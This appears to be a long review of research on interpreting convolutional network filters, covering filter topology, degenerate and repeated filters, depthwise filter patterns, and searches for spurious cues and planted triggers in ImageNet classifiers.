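| Colour CIFAR-10, first layer | 200 | 14% | One circle |
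| Colour CIFAR-10, first layer | 100 | 35% | Three circles |
| Colour CIFAR-10 without max-pooling | 200 | 32% | Two circles |

The two results for the first layer of the colour networks come from the same 11,520 filters. They are compatible, since a looser threshold can add the secondary circles to the primary one, as it did for photographs. But "one circle" and "three circles" describe a set of filters at a particular setting, and the settings vary too much for a direct comparison between layers or data sets. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson do not explain how they chose each pair of values. A fairer comparison would apply a range of thresholds to every set and report which shapes persist.

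Keeping a fixed percentage of filters also discards the same share whether or not any of them are meaningless. Keeping 30% would discard 70% of even a perfectly clean set. Neither 2018 paper tests whether a network's accuracy falls when the discarded filters are deleted or set to zero. That test would show whether they are spurious or merely uncommon.

The setting *k* = 200 can even remove a filter that every network learns. Suppose each of the 100 MNIST networks has exactly one filter for a certain pattern, and all 100 copies are nearly identical. Each copy has only 99 close neighbours, so its 200th nearest neighbour must be a different kind of filter. If that filter is far away, the threshold discards all 100 copies. A pattern that each network learns three times forms a group of 300 and easily passes the threshold. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson wanted to ignore outliers caused by random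 training, but a filter that appears in every run is clearly not one of them. It may matter a great deal, like the lone detector of tiny circles in InceptionV1.

### A simpler way to measure the circle

The primary circle may have a more ordinary cause than the network's need for edges. Subtracting the mean from a 3 × 3 grid leaves gradual changes from one side to the other as the smoothest patterns, and these are the patterns on the circle. Ghrist compares the circle to an early term in a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function by a constant, then a slope, then a curve. Any set of filters in which neighbouring weights tend to be similar could therefore produce a primary circle. The circle would still be real, but it would be less surprising in the later layers, where the slices no longer correspond to patterns of brightness.

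If the circle is all one is interested in, one can measure it without any topology. For a centred and normalised filter *w*, the share of its pattern that is an edge is

*s* = (*w*·*x*)²/6 + (*w*·*y*)²/6,

where *x* is the grid with rows of −1, 0, 1 and *y* is the same grid turned by 90 degrees. The share is 1 for every filter on the primary circle and 0 for a horizontal or vertical stripe through the centre. It averages 0.25 for random filters, because edges occupy two of the eight dimensions left after centring. This score needs no threshold, keeps the rare filters and gives a number for each layer. It would have missed the second circle in the networks without max-pooling, however, so the topological method is more useful for exploring a set of filters than for measuring a pattern that is already known.

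### Reading the graphs by eye

Although a computer draws the Mapper graphs, people still have to decide what they show. The two 2018 papers both describe how the first layer of the grey CIFAR-10 networks changed during training, measured in iterations, or small updates to the weights. They date the changes differently:

| Event | Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson | Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson |
|---|---|---|
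| Primary circle appears in the first layer | 400 iterations | 200 iterations |
| It breaks up or begins to degrade | 500 iterations | About 900 iterations |
| A circle begins to appear in the second layer | 2,000 iterations | 1,000 or 2,000 iterations |

The circle therefore lasts about 100 iterations in one account and about 700 in the other, although the same two people wrote both. The companion paper helps explain the difference. Most of the graphs are what it calls "carpets", filled sheets of dots made by sorting the filters by two coordinates. The circle is visible only in the colours of the dots, which show how many filters each dot contains, so someone has to judge when the brightly coloured dots form a ring and when the ring has broken.

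In both accounts, a circle forms early in the first layer and later breaks up, and another appears in the second layer. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson add that the first layer looks close to random after 100 iterations, which is some reassurance that the method doesn't find a circle in every set of filters. But their suggestion that the second layer may be compensating for the changes in the first depends on the order and timing of these events.

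Barcodes would have given a number for each stage of training. *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions* (2026) applies the same kind of density threshold, then tracks a single summary of the barcode as the filters develop.

### Later work on filter topology

*Topological Convolutional Layers for Deep Learning* (Love, Filippenko and colleagues, 2023) builds networks using the circle and the Klein bottle. Some layers have fixed filters that correspond to points on one of the two shapes, and others connect two units only if their filters lie close together on the shape. The paper reports that these networks learn faster, need less data and generalise better than conventional ones. In 2026, *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* still credited such layers with these advantages.

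Love and colleagues compute their filters from a formula rather than taking them from trained networks, so their results are evidence that edges and stripes make good filters, but not that the density of learned filters shows how an ordinary network works. *Topological Deep Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, said that the trained weights are "exactly" the common image patches around the Klein bottle. The 2018 results do not support so strong a claim, because they include bullseyes and a circle with no counterpart among those patches. The 2023 version says only that earlier work "suggested" a correspondence.

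*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes TopoAct, a program that uses Mapper to group the activations of one layer and adds computed images to the dots of the resulting graph. In InceptionV1, one path through the graph split into a branch whose images showed animal legs and another whose images showed distorted faces. The graph shows which activations are alike, and the images suggest what they have in common, though with all the weaknesses of computed images. Fel and colleagues' continuous loop of curve detectors is also the shape of a set of activations, not of spatial filters.

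### Does a clearer circle mean a better network?

The boldest claim in Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson's 2018 work is that a simple shape among the filters indicates how well a network will handle new images. They measured the strength of the circle by the lifetime of its longest-lived loop, which was 1.27 for networks trained on SVHN and 1.10 for those trained on MNIST. As they had predicted, the networks with the stronger circle did better on the other dataset. A network trained on SVHN scored 54% on MNIST, whereas one trained on MNIST scored 11% on SVHN. They also found that, during training, the loop's lifetime was related to accuracy on new images from the same dataset.

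This is weak evidence for a general rule. SVHN is more varied than MNIST, which alone could explain both the stronger circle and the better transfer. Many properties of a network change as its accuracy rises during training, so a relation between the circle and accuracy over time does not show that the circle can be used to distinguish a good trained network from a poor one.

The grey CIFAR-10 networks even showed the opposite pattern. Their first layer had a primary circle after a few hundred iterations but had lost it by 70,000, when the networks were about 77% accurate. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found a circle in the second layer, but a measure is hard to use for prediction if we have to apply it to another layer when the first one fails.

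In *Convolutional Persistence as a Remedy to Neural Model Analysis*, Khramtsova, Zuccon and colleagues (2023) propose a measure intended to determine how well a network generalises to a test set, based on the persistent homology of whole convolutional filters. In a 2023 review of the 2018 results, Ballester and colleagues still describe the link between simple shapes and generalisation as a possible correlation.

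Findings about a related measure, neural persistence, give a reason for caution. It also summarises a network's weights by topology, but it treats a layer's weights as the connections of a graph and does not compare the patterns of filters. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) found that neural persistence depends mainly on how much the weights vary and how concentrated the large ones are. In the later layers of deep networks, it was roughly equivalent to the variance of the weights, which is much simpler to compute.

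Their finding does not apply directly to the primary circle, because Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson normalise every filter, which removes differences in overall size. But the lifetime of the loop could still be a proxy for something equally simple, such as the edge score above. One could test this by training many networks of the same design to different levels of accuracy on new data, and checking whether the loop's lifetime predicts that accuracy better than the edge score does.

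## Empty, repeated and random filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, defined what makes a filter meaningless and then counted the filters that fit the definition, rather than discarding a fixed share by density. They collected 1,464,797,156 spatial filters of size 3 × 3 from 21,436 layers of 647 publicly available networks. One person looking at each filter for one second would need 46 years to see them all. The networks perform eleven tasks, such as detecting objects and generating images, and 355 of them classify ImageNet photographs.

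### Three faults and how they look

Gavrikov and Keuper look for spatial filters that are close to zero, repeat one another, or are still random. They call all three faults degeneration.

A near-zero filter adds almost nothing to the activation map. The follow-up paper *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022) sets the cut-off at one hundredth of the largest weight in the layer. If that weight is 0.5, a filter whose rows are all 0.004, 0, −0.004 counts as near zero. It looks blank in a gallery where all filters share one brightness scale, because its outer columns differ from grey by about one of the screen's 256 levels. If the gallery instead sets the scale separately for each filter, the same filter looks like a perfect edge detector.

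Repeated filters are stronger and weaker copies of the same pattern. Each copy may look clear and sensible on its own, and the copies are scattered across the gallery because the order of the filters is arbitrary, so the repetition is easy to miss. A viewer who does notice may take it as a sign that the pattern is important, and the pattern would also score as important in a density count.

A random filter has weights that are unrelated to their neighbours, as they were before training. It should look like static, but with only nine pixels, static can resemble a pattern by chance. By the edge score from the previous section, an edge accounts for at least 80% of the pattern in one random filter in 125. An untrained layer with 262,144 spatial filters would therefore contain about 2,100 that look convincingly like edge detectors, and a viewer looking for good examples would find them.

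### Two numbers for each layer

The first measure, which Gavrikov and Keuper call sparsity, is the share of near-zero filters:

S = (number of near-zero spatial filters) / (*c* × *d*),

where *c* and *d* are the numbers of input and output channels. Because the cut-off is relative, a single weight can change the result. If the largest weight in the layer grew from 0.5 to 5, the cut-off would rise from 0.005 to 0.05, and many filters would count as near zero without having changed. Zeiler and Fergus saw a few filters come to dominate a layer in 2013, so this could happen in practice.

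The second measure uses PCA on all the spatial filters in a layer. Since each filter has nine coordinates, PCA finds nine directions, and *aᵢ* is the share of the variance along direction *i*. The entropy of these shares is

H = −(*a*₁ log₁₀ *a*₁ + *a*₂ log₁₀ *a*₂ + … + *a*₉ log₁₀ *a*₉).

If all the filters are copies of one pattern at different strengths, all the variance lies along one direction. Then *a*₁ is 1 and the other shares are 0. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and a share of 0 adds nothing, so H = 0. If the variance is the same in all nine directions, each share is 1/9 and

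H = −9 × (1/9) × log₁₀(1/9) = log₁₀ 9 ≈ 0.95.

When variance is spread evenly over five directions, H is log₁₀ 5, or about 0.70. One can therefore read 10^H as the number of directions the layer effectively uses.

Low entropy is a sign of repetition, but a layer with high entropy can also contain many repeated filters. Suppose a layer consists of a thousand copies of each of eighteen patterns, where each pattern has a single weight of 1 or −1 in one of the nine positions and zeros elsewhere. The variance is equal in all nine directions, so H is 0.95 and the layer counts as random. A density count would reveal the eighteen groups.

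To decide when a layer is random, Gavrikov and Keuper generated random filters on a computer. They drew sets of between 2 and about two million, repeated this 1,000 times for each size, and fitted a curve to the lowest entropy they saw:

T(*n*) = 1.26 / (1 + e^(−0.89 (log₂ *n* − 2.30))) − 0.31,

where *n* is the number of spatial filters. The threshold depends on *n* because a small random set will vary more in some directions than in others by chance. It is 0.72 for 16 filters, 0.90 for 64 and 0.95 for 4,096. A layer whose entropy exceeds the threshold counts as random.

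There is no comparable baseline for empty or repeated filters. A computer can generate a random layer for comparison, but it cannot generate one with the right amount of repetition. Gavrikov and Keuper could use only averages, which vary with depth and between networks, so they recommend setting the thresholds for these two faults case by case.

### What the 647 networks contain

On average, 12% of a layer's spatial filters are near zero, but few layers are close to this average. The share is below 1% in 56.5% of layers and above 50% in 9.9%. The layers with a share of at least 1% must therefore average between 26% and 28%. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson were right that networks contain spurious filters, but most layers contain hardly any near-zero ones.

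The average entropy is 0.69, equivalent to about five directions. It falls from 0.75 (between five and six directions) in early layers to 0.5 (about three) in late ones. The share of near-zero filters changes less, ranging from 9.9% to 14%, and is highest in the last fifth of the network.

Both faults are worse in networks that are too large for their task. Gavrikov and Keuper deliberately trained such networks on small images from datasets such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Their ResNet-101 has nearly eight times as many 3 × 3 spatial filters as their ResNet-14, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.8 percentage points higher (93.4% compared with 92.6%). The oversized networks had more near-zero filters than ImageNet classifiers, especially in later layers, and the entropy of some late layers was close to zero. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that there were no more useful patterns for these layers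 to learn, so they produced only copies. They attribute the near-zero filters to the penalty on large weights during training, which shrinks any weight that does little to reduce the error.

High accuracy does not rule out these faults. In an earlier study of 391 networks, *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022), Gavrikov and Keuper found many degenerate filters in large networks that performed well.

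Some image generators are trained against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish their images from real ones. The discriminators' filters looked almost random even after successful training. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that by then the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two. But random-looking filters are not necessarily useless, since Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson's networks classified MNIST digits well even with a random first layer.

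### Differences between networks

Gavrikov and Keuper also wanted to know whether networks trained for different purposes learn different filters. They divided every filter by its largest weight and ran PCA on the whole collection. For each group of networks, they recorded how the filters were distributed along each of the nine directions. The difference between two groups is

D = Σ *aᵢ* Σ (*P* − *Q*) log(*P*/*Q*).

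The inner sum runs over 70 intervals along direction *i*, and *P* and *Q* are the shares of each group's filters that fall in a given interval. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

The differences were mostly small, even between networks trained on very different images. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that most of the differences they found come from degeneration, not from different patterns. Networks trained on medical scans, for instance, stood out because their distributions had sharp spikes, a sign of many nearly identical filters. Handwriting networks also stood out, and someone comparing galleries could easily have concluded that handwriting requires unusual filters, but all of these networks were deliberately oversized.

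Their own check only partly supports this conclusion. When they removed the degenerate layers, using provisional thresholds based partly on the averages in their data, the classifiers differed less from networks for other tasks. But across groups of networks, they found no clear correlation between the share of degenerate layers and the size of the differences. They suspect that their choice of thresholds explains this. They also warn that removing more low-entropy layers makes the remaining distributions more alike, so a strict enough threshold could produce the expected result by itself. Degeneration explains some striking outliers but may not explain most of the differences.

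D also helps address Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson's worry about the randomness of training. Gavrikov and Keuper trained a small network, ResNet-9, repeatedly on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, and D stayed below 0.00053. For MobileNetV2, it reached 0.026. The overall mix of patterns is therefore very similar from run to run, at least in some designs. This does not show that a particular rare filter recurs, because one filter among hundreds of thousands has almost no effect on D.

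### Whether degenerate filters do harm

According to the abstract of *CNN Filter DB*, degenerate filters make networks less robust and less suitable for fine-tuning (training an existing network further for a new task). However, Gavrikov and Keuper report no fine-tuning experiment, and they do not delete or repair degenerate filters to see whether a network improves.

To study robustness, Gavrikov and Keuper's follow-up paper compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same 13 designs. In adversarial training, a network learns from images with small changes chosen to make it fail. The robust networks had fewer near-zero filters and more varied patterns. The first PCA direction accounted for 67% of the variance in the ordinary networks and 39% in the robust ones. Applying the entropy formula to the published shares for all nine directions gives 0.52 for the ordinary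 networks and 0.75 for the robust ones.

This comparison shows that how a network is trained affects its filters, although some of the robust networks also had extra training images, so adversarial training may not be the only cause. The comparison does not show that varied filters make a network robust, because the training could produce both. Ordinary ImageNet networks are evidence against a simple link, since their filters score very well on these measures and the networks still fail on altered images. The robust networks are also worse at recognising unaltered images, with an average accuracy of 86.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary ones. Gavrikov and Keuper accept that good filters are not enough for robustness, and they leave open whether improving the filters directly would help.

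The follow-up's most specific finding came from looking at first-layer filters. In the robust networks, many of these filters just add up the colour channels at a single pixel and show no edge or stripe. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that small changes to the image disappear when the network replaces the negative values in the filters' output with zero. They compared activation maps for original and altered photographs and saw that the changes had vanished from parts of the image. This explanation would have been hard to reach from the share of near-zero filters or the entropy.

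An earlier experiment did intervene on the filters. Aygün, Aytar and Ekenel (2017), in *Exploiting Convolution Filter Patterns for Transfer Learning*, sorted the 3 × 3 spatial filters of AlexNet and VGG16 into ten groups with k-means, a program that places each point in the group with the nearest average. Several of the averages had their weight on one side of the grid, much like edges. Aygün and colleagues then modelled the distribution of VGG16's filters and trained another network with a penalty for filters that would be unlikely under this model. After a short first round of training on photographs of places, they fine-tuned the network to recognise places in clip art and sketches. These are the shares of images for which the right answer was among the network's best five:

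| First round of training | Clip art | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 iterations | 60.45% | 33.05% |
| 25,000 iterations with the penalty | 62.25% | 40.75% |
| 50,000 iterations | 63.0% | 37.65% |
| 50,000 iterations with the penalty | 64.5% | 41.1% |
| Full training on ImageNet | 64.8% | 53.6% |

The penalty helped in all four comparisons, and on sketches it helped more after the shorter training. In a separate test with photographs, the benefit had almost disappeared by 50,000 iterations. This suggests that the mix of filters affects how well a briefly trained network transfers. But the penalty pulls filters towards everything VGG16 learned, including any copies and near-zero filters, so the experiment does not test whether degenerate filters hurt transfer.

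### Repetition in depthwise networks

Many newer networks use depthwise convolutions, in which each unit has one spatial filter and applies it to a single input channel. A separate step then mixes the channels. A layer with 256 channels in and out therefore needs 256 spatial filters instead of 65,536. ConvNeXt V2-tiny, one such network, has 6,624 depthwise filters, each 7 × 7 pixels, so one person could look through them all in under two hours.

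Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) began *Unveiling the Unseen* by looking at random samples of filters. Those from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet seemed to have no structure, while depthwise filters showed clear patterns in every layer. The first impression is partly wrong, because people looking at a sample of tiny slices missed structure that was there. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson had found a circle of edges among the densest filters in nearly every layer of VGG16, and the group averages of Aygün and colleagues also resembled edges.

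To count the depthwise patterns, Babaiee and colleagues trained a network to compress each filter to a single number between 0 and 1 and reconstruct it from that number. Reconstructing filters from the numbers in order produced a spectrum of typical filters, which people divided by eye into ten kinds and named. The most common were a centre that contrasts with its surroundings and the reverse of that pattern, followed by crosses, edge-like filters and, least often, stripe-like ones. In ConvNeXt V2-tiny, crosses became more common with depth and dominated the last layer. The contrasting centre, the most frequent pattern in these depthwise filters, is the bullseye that did not fit on the Klein bottle in 2018 and looked like an exception in another type of network.

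A program assigned a filter to a kind if its cosine similarity to a typical filter of that kind was above 0.7. This is a fairly loose match, since at 0.7 the typical filter accounts for only about half of the pattern (0.7² = 0.49). It still excludes noise, because fewer than one random 7 × 7 filter in ten million would come that close to a given pattern. Nearly 2% of random 3 × 3 filters would, which may help explain why the method fitted 3 × 3 filters poorly. Babaiee and colleagues used k-means for those instead.

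By this standard, the program could classify 95% of the filters in ConvNeXt-tiny but only 57% in ConvMixer, another depthwise network. Babaiee and colleagues say that more accurate networks generally had more filters that fit a kind. The ten networks they list in the main text support this only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Size and training data show a clearer pattern in ConvNeXt V2:

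| Version | Weights | Share classified, standard ImageNet | Share classified, larger ImageNet set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28 million | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Large | 198 million | 90.8% | 96.6% |
| Huge | 660 million | 82.1% | 92.4% |

The share of filters that fit one of the ten kinds falls as the network grows and rises with more training data. One would expect this if networks that are large for their data contain more degenerate filters, as Gavrikov and Keuper found with 3 × 3 filters. However, a filter that fits none of the ten kinds could also be rare but useful.

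Gavrikov and Keuper count repetition as a fault, whereas Babaiee and colleagues see it as a sign that the network has learned a small set of basic patterns. Both can be right. Identical filters in a depthwise layer act on different channels, so they produce different activation maps. Identical slices of an ordinary filter also act on different channels. Low entropy therefore shows that the patterns are alike, but not that the network could do without any of them.

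Later experiments tested repetition by changing the filters. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought*, replaced thousands of trained filters in ConvNeXt V2 with rescaled and shifted versions of a few, and accuracy fell only slightly. They also trained networks whose depthwise filters were fixed from the start and drawn from a set of eight, again with little loss of accuracy on ImageNet. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) found that idealised filters computed from a formula worked almost as well as learned ones. The formula starts from a bell-shaped blur and takes differences between neighbouring positions, which gives edge-like patterns.

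These are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than the clusters alone. They show that small differences between filters of the same kind matter little in such networks. Each channel still had a filter, so the results do not show that the network needs fewer filters in total.

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues argue from networks trained on different image datasets that deep depthwise filters remain general and do not specialise in particular classes. Late units can still detect dogs or cars, because the step that mixes the channels can make a unit specific.

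## Looking for features that respond to the wrong thing

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) computed images for the classes of a Google network to check whether it had learned the right features. A fork, for instance, should have a handle and two to four tines, but its size and colour shouldn't matter. The images of dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm.

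It is easy to see that the arm is a spurious cue, but harder to tell from the picture what errors it causes. The network might fail to recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor, or it might mistake a bare arm for a dumbbell. Testing it on photographs of each would show whether it makes these mistakes, but Mordvintsev and colleagues report no such test. They also don't say how many classes they inspected, so the example doesn't show how common such cues are.

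### Five features for each class

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) searched systematically for spurious cues used by a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units in the layer just before the class scores. A unit that detects water, for example, is legitimate for lakes but spurious for ducks, so each unit has to be judged separately for each class. With 1,000 classes, that makes over two million judgements.

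To reduce this number, they ranked the units for each class *i* by importance:

importance of unit *j* = (mean activation of *j*) × (weight from *j* to the score of class *i*),

where the mean covers the training photographs that the network assigns to the class. A unit with a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the score on average, so it ranks above a unit with a mean of 3 and a weight of 0.1. Singla and Feizi kept the top five units for each of 232 classes, which left 1,160 items to judge. They chose many of the classes because networks classified them especially well or especially badly.

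Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two panels for each item. One described the class with its name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs. The other showed the five photographs in the class that most activated the unit, with heatmaps of where the unit was active and versions of the photographs altered to activate it more. The altered versions helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered photograph showed that the unit responded to the wires. Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained network because people can see the alterations it produces more easily than those computed from an ordinary network.

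The workers decided whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each item, and it counted as spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

They judged 160 of the 1,160 features (14%) to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five features were spurious. Every rank had at least 19 spurious features, and the fourth and fifth ranks had more than the others, so looking further down the list would probably have revealed more.

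### Adding noise to the cue

Singla and Feizi needed more than five photographs of each feature to test whether these features affect a network's answers. They took the 65 photographs in the class that activated the unit most and used the heatmaps to mark the relevant areas. Other workers compared the strongest five of the 65 with the weakest five and judged that the heatmaps showed the same pattern for 152 of the 160 spurious features. This is encouraging after the forced-choice experiments, in which a unit's strongest images were a poor guide to weaker ones. However, the 65 photographs were only the top 5% of the class.

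They then added random noise to the marked areas:

altered image = x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where x is the photograph, z is random noise, m is the heatmap with values from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the heatmap is 1, and 0.05 where it is 0.2. People can still easily recognise the contents of the photograph.

An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the drake photographs. Adding noise to a spurious area, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to a part of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one genuine feature. This comparison is lenient, since one such pair of features is enough for a class to count.

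Water usually covers more of a photograph than a duck's head does, so the water may have received more noise. But Singla and Feizi found similar results when they made the total amounts of noise roughly equal. The heatmaps are also imprecise, so some of the noise may have fallen on the duck. Still, the test supports the workers' judgement that the network was using something other than the bird. It does not show that water alone would make the network predict "drake".

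Across four ordinary networks, adding noise to spurious areas reduced average accuracy about as much as adding it to the objects. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes, with more than a million marked areas. In its comparison of 42 networks, transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks were.

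### A feeder without a hummingbird

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for cues that are enough by themselves to make a network choose a class. They call such a cue harmful. They found that bird feeders are a harmful cue for hummingbirds, although only about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds clearly show a feeder.

Singla and Feizi's ranking can miss a cue like this because it uses averages. Suppose a feeder adds 4 to the hummingbird score in 15% of the photographs and nothing in the rest, while wings add 1.5 in half of the photographs and 2.5 in the other half. The feeder adds 0.6 on average and the wings add 2, so the wings rank much higher. But the feeder's contribution has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 × 4² = 2.04, compared with 0.25 for the wings.

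Neuhaus and colleagues ran PCA on the units' contributions to each class score, which finds the mixtures of units that vary most within the class. They computed an image for each of the top 128 mixtures, starting from plain grey. They then kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class, which favours cues that can lead to that classification without the object.

A machine-learning researcher then looked at the computed image, five photographs and their heatmaps for each mixture. The researcher marked a mixture as spurious only if the computed image mainly showed something other than the object, the photographs consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. Each class took about 45 seconds, so all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. A second person checked the 337 mixtures the first had marked and rejected 15. This check could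 remove false alarms but could not find cues the first person had missed.

| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes searched | 232 | 1,000 |
| Features shown per class | 5 | 10 |
| Features judged | 1,160 | 10,000 |
| Spurious features | 160 (14%) | 322 (3%) |
| Classes with at least one | 93 (40%) | 233 (23%) |
| Check on the cue | Noise added to it | Real photographs of it without the object |

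The second search has a lower yield partly because its criteria are stricter. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the earlier approach, applied to all of ImageNet, found 630 spurious features in 357 classes but missed the feeders, the graffiti on freight cars and the plants around koalas.

To check the cues, the researchers searched nine million photographs for images that strongly activated a mixture but did not show the object. They found photographs of feeders that four networks all classified as hummingbirds, including some with bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The networks also classified graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Three of the four networks had ordinary training and played no part in the inspection, so the cues probably come from the training photographs rather than from an oddity of the inspected network.

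Neuhaus and colleagues then collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They kept only photographs that at least two of the four networks misclassified, so the collection shows that these errors happen but not how often a cue such as a feeder causes one. It is still useful for comparing networks. They measured how often a network assigns the class a higher probability for a photograph of a real member than for a photograph of the cue alone. A perfect network would score 1. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 after training on standard ImageNet and 0.910 when it had first been trained on a larger version with many more classes.

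The labels from these 13 hours of looking can also be used to repair a network, by subtracting a spurious mixture's contribution whenever it raises the class score. This improved the inspected network's result from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. The repair helped ConvNeXt-L, a stronger network, much less, raising its result only to 0.819 with no change in accuracy.

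### Triggers that researchers planted

Neither search shows how many cues it missed, because nobody has a full list of the cues in ImageNet. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting cues of their own. They briefly retrained a ResNet-50 on data in which certain triggers came with a wrong label, then tested whether people could identify the triggers from computed images.

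The twelve planted triggers were of three kinds. Four were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network classify the image as a bullfrog. Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans. The other four were ordinary objects, which most resemble natural spurious cues. A fork, for example, made the network output "cicada" for 31% of test images, whereas the pasted pictures worked in at least 92%.

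For each trigger, people saw ten images made by one of nine tools and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people tested each tool.

| Tool | What people saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Computed patches that change the network's answer | No convincing success |
| Feature visualization, standard version (two tools) | Images computed for the class or for units inside the network | No convincing success |
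| Feature visualization drawn by a small network, inner units | Images computed for ten units that raise the class score | In between |
| The same, class unit | Images computed for the class | Among the best |
| Adversarial patch | Computed patches that work in many photographs | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two tools) | Patches drawn by an image generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Patches of real images | Among the best |

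The best tool had a success rate of 49%, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, a page about a later competition. Another group, who saw the images from all nine tools, did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin. No tool succeeded with the style triggers.

Images of inner units were less helpful than images of the class itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognises a trigger through many units together, and that individual units also show features unrelated to it. If so, looking through units one at a time may not be a good way to find a fault.

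Even a score of 49% may be too high, because people chose from eight options that always included the correct one, and nobody inspecting a real network has such a list. Casper and colleagues suspect that some useless images happened to resemble the right option more than the other options. They also warn that planted triggers may be easier to find than natural faults because networks learn them so strongly.

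They also tested 16 methods that highlight the important parts of an image, using images that contained a pasted trigger. Most struggled to outperform a simple edge detector at marking the trigger. Only covering parts of the image, as Zeiler and Fergus had done, consistently did better.

### The secret triggers

The network also contained four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of the competition's challenges was to identify them. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries identified all four, two found three, and one found only one. One of the two winning methods also set a new record on the original twelve triggers, but style triggers remained very difficult.

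Both entries that found all four triggers compared the altered network with an unaltered one. TextCAVs, for example, measures how sensitive a class score is to many different words and lists those that matter more in the altered network. This comparison helps greatly with planted triggers but would be much less useful for natural cues, because an inspector looking for the bird feeder has no clean network to compare against if every available network learned from similar photographs. The comparison isn't essential for finding triggers, since the two entries that found three do not describe using one.

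The potted plant made the network answer "punching bag", but one entrant guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves. Boxing gloves could well be a natural cue for punching bags. If so, the entrant found a real fault, but the guess is scored as a failure because that fault was not the planted one.

### Cues that the viewer does not expect

An arm in a computed image of a dumbbell is easy to notice without a warning, but other cues are less conspicuous. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images from other classes and required the network to reassign more than 85% of them to the class associated with the cue.

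In the user study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some knew about the possible cues. Participants saw heatmaps, a ranking of concepts by importance (a method called TCAV), the most influential training images, or just the network's answers. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
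|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept ranking | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned never clearly rejected the faulty network. Those who had been warned clearly rejected it only when shown the concept ranking, which can list the cue by name. Heatmaps and concept rankings lowered the unwarned participants' ratings from 4 to 3, so the explanations may have made them somewhat more doubtful.

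In a separate analysis, Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps often highlighted a tag even when the network did not rely on it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Like the planted styles, blur is hard to point to as a separate object. Singla and Feizi warn that their method might also miss cues with no particular location.

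*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare types of explanation for this task.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test computed images or the top-activating images of single units, so their results don't contradict the two ImageNet searches. The tasks were also very different. Singla and Feizi's workers didn't have to suspect water in advance, because the ranking had already selected the feature and the form asked whether it was part of the object. The participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had to judge a whole network and think of that question themselves.

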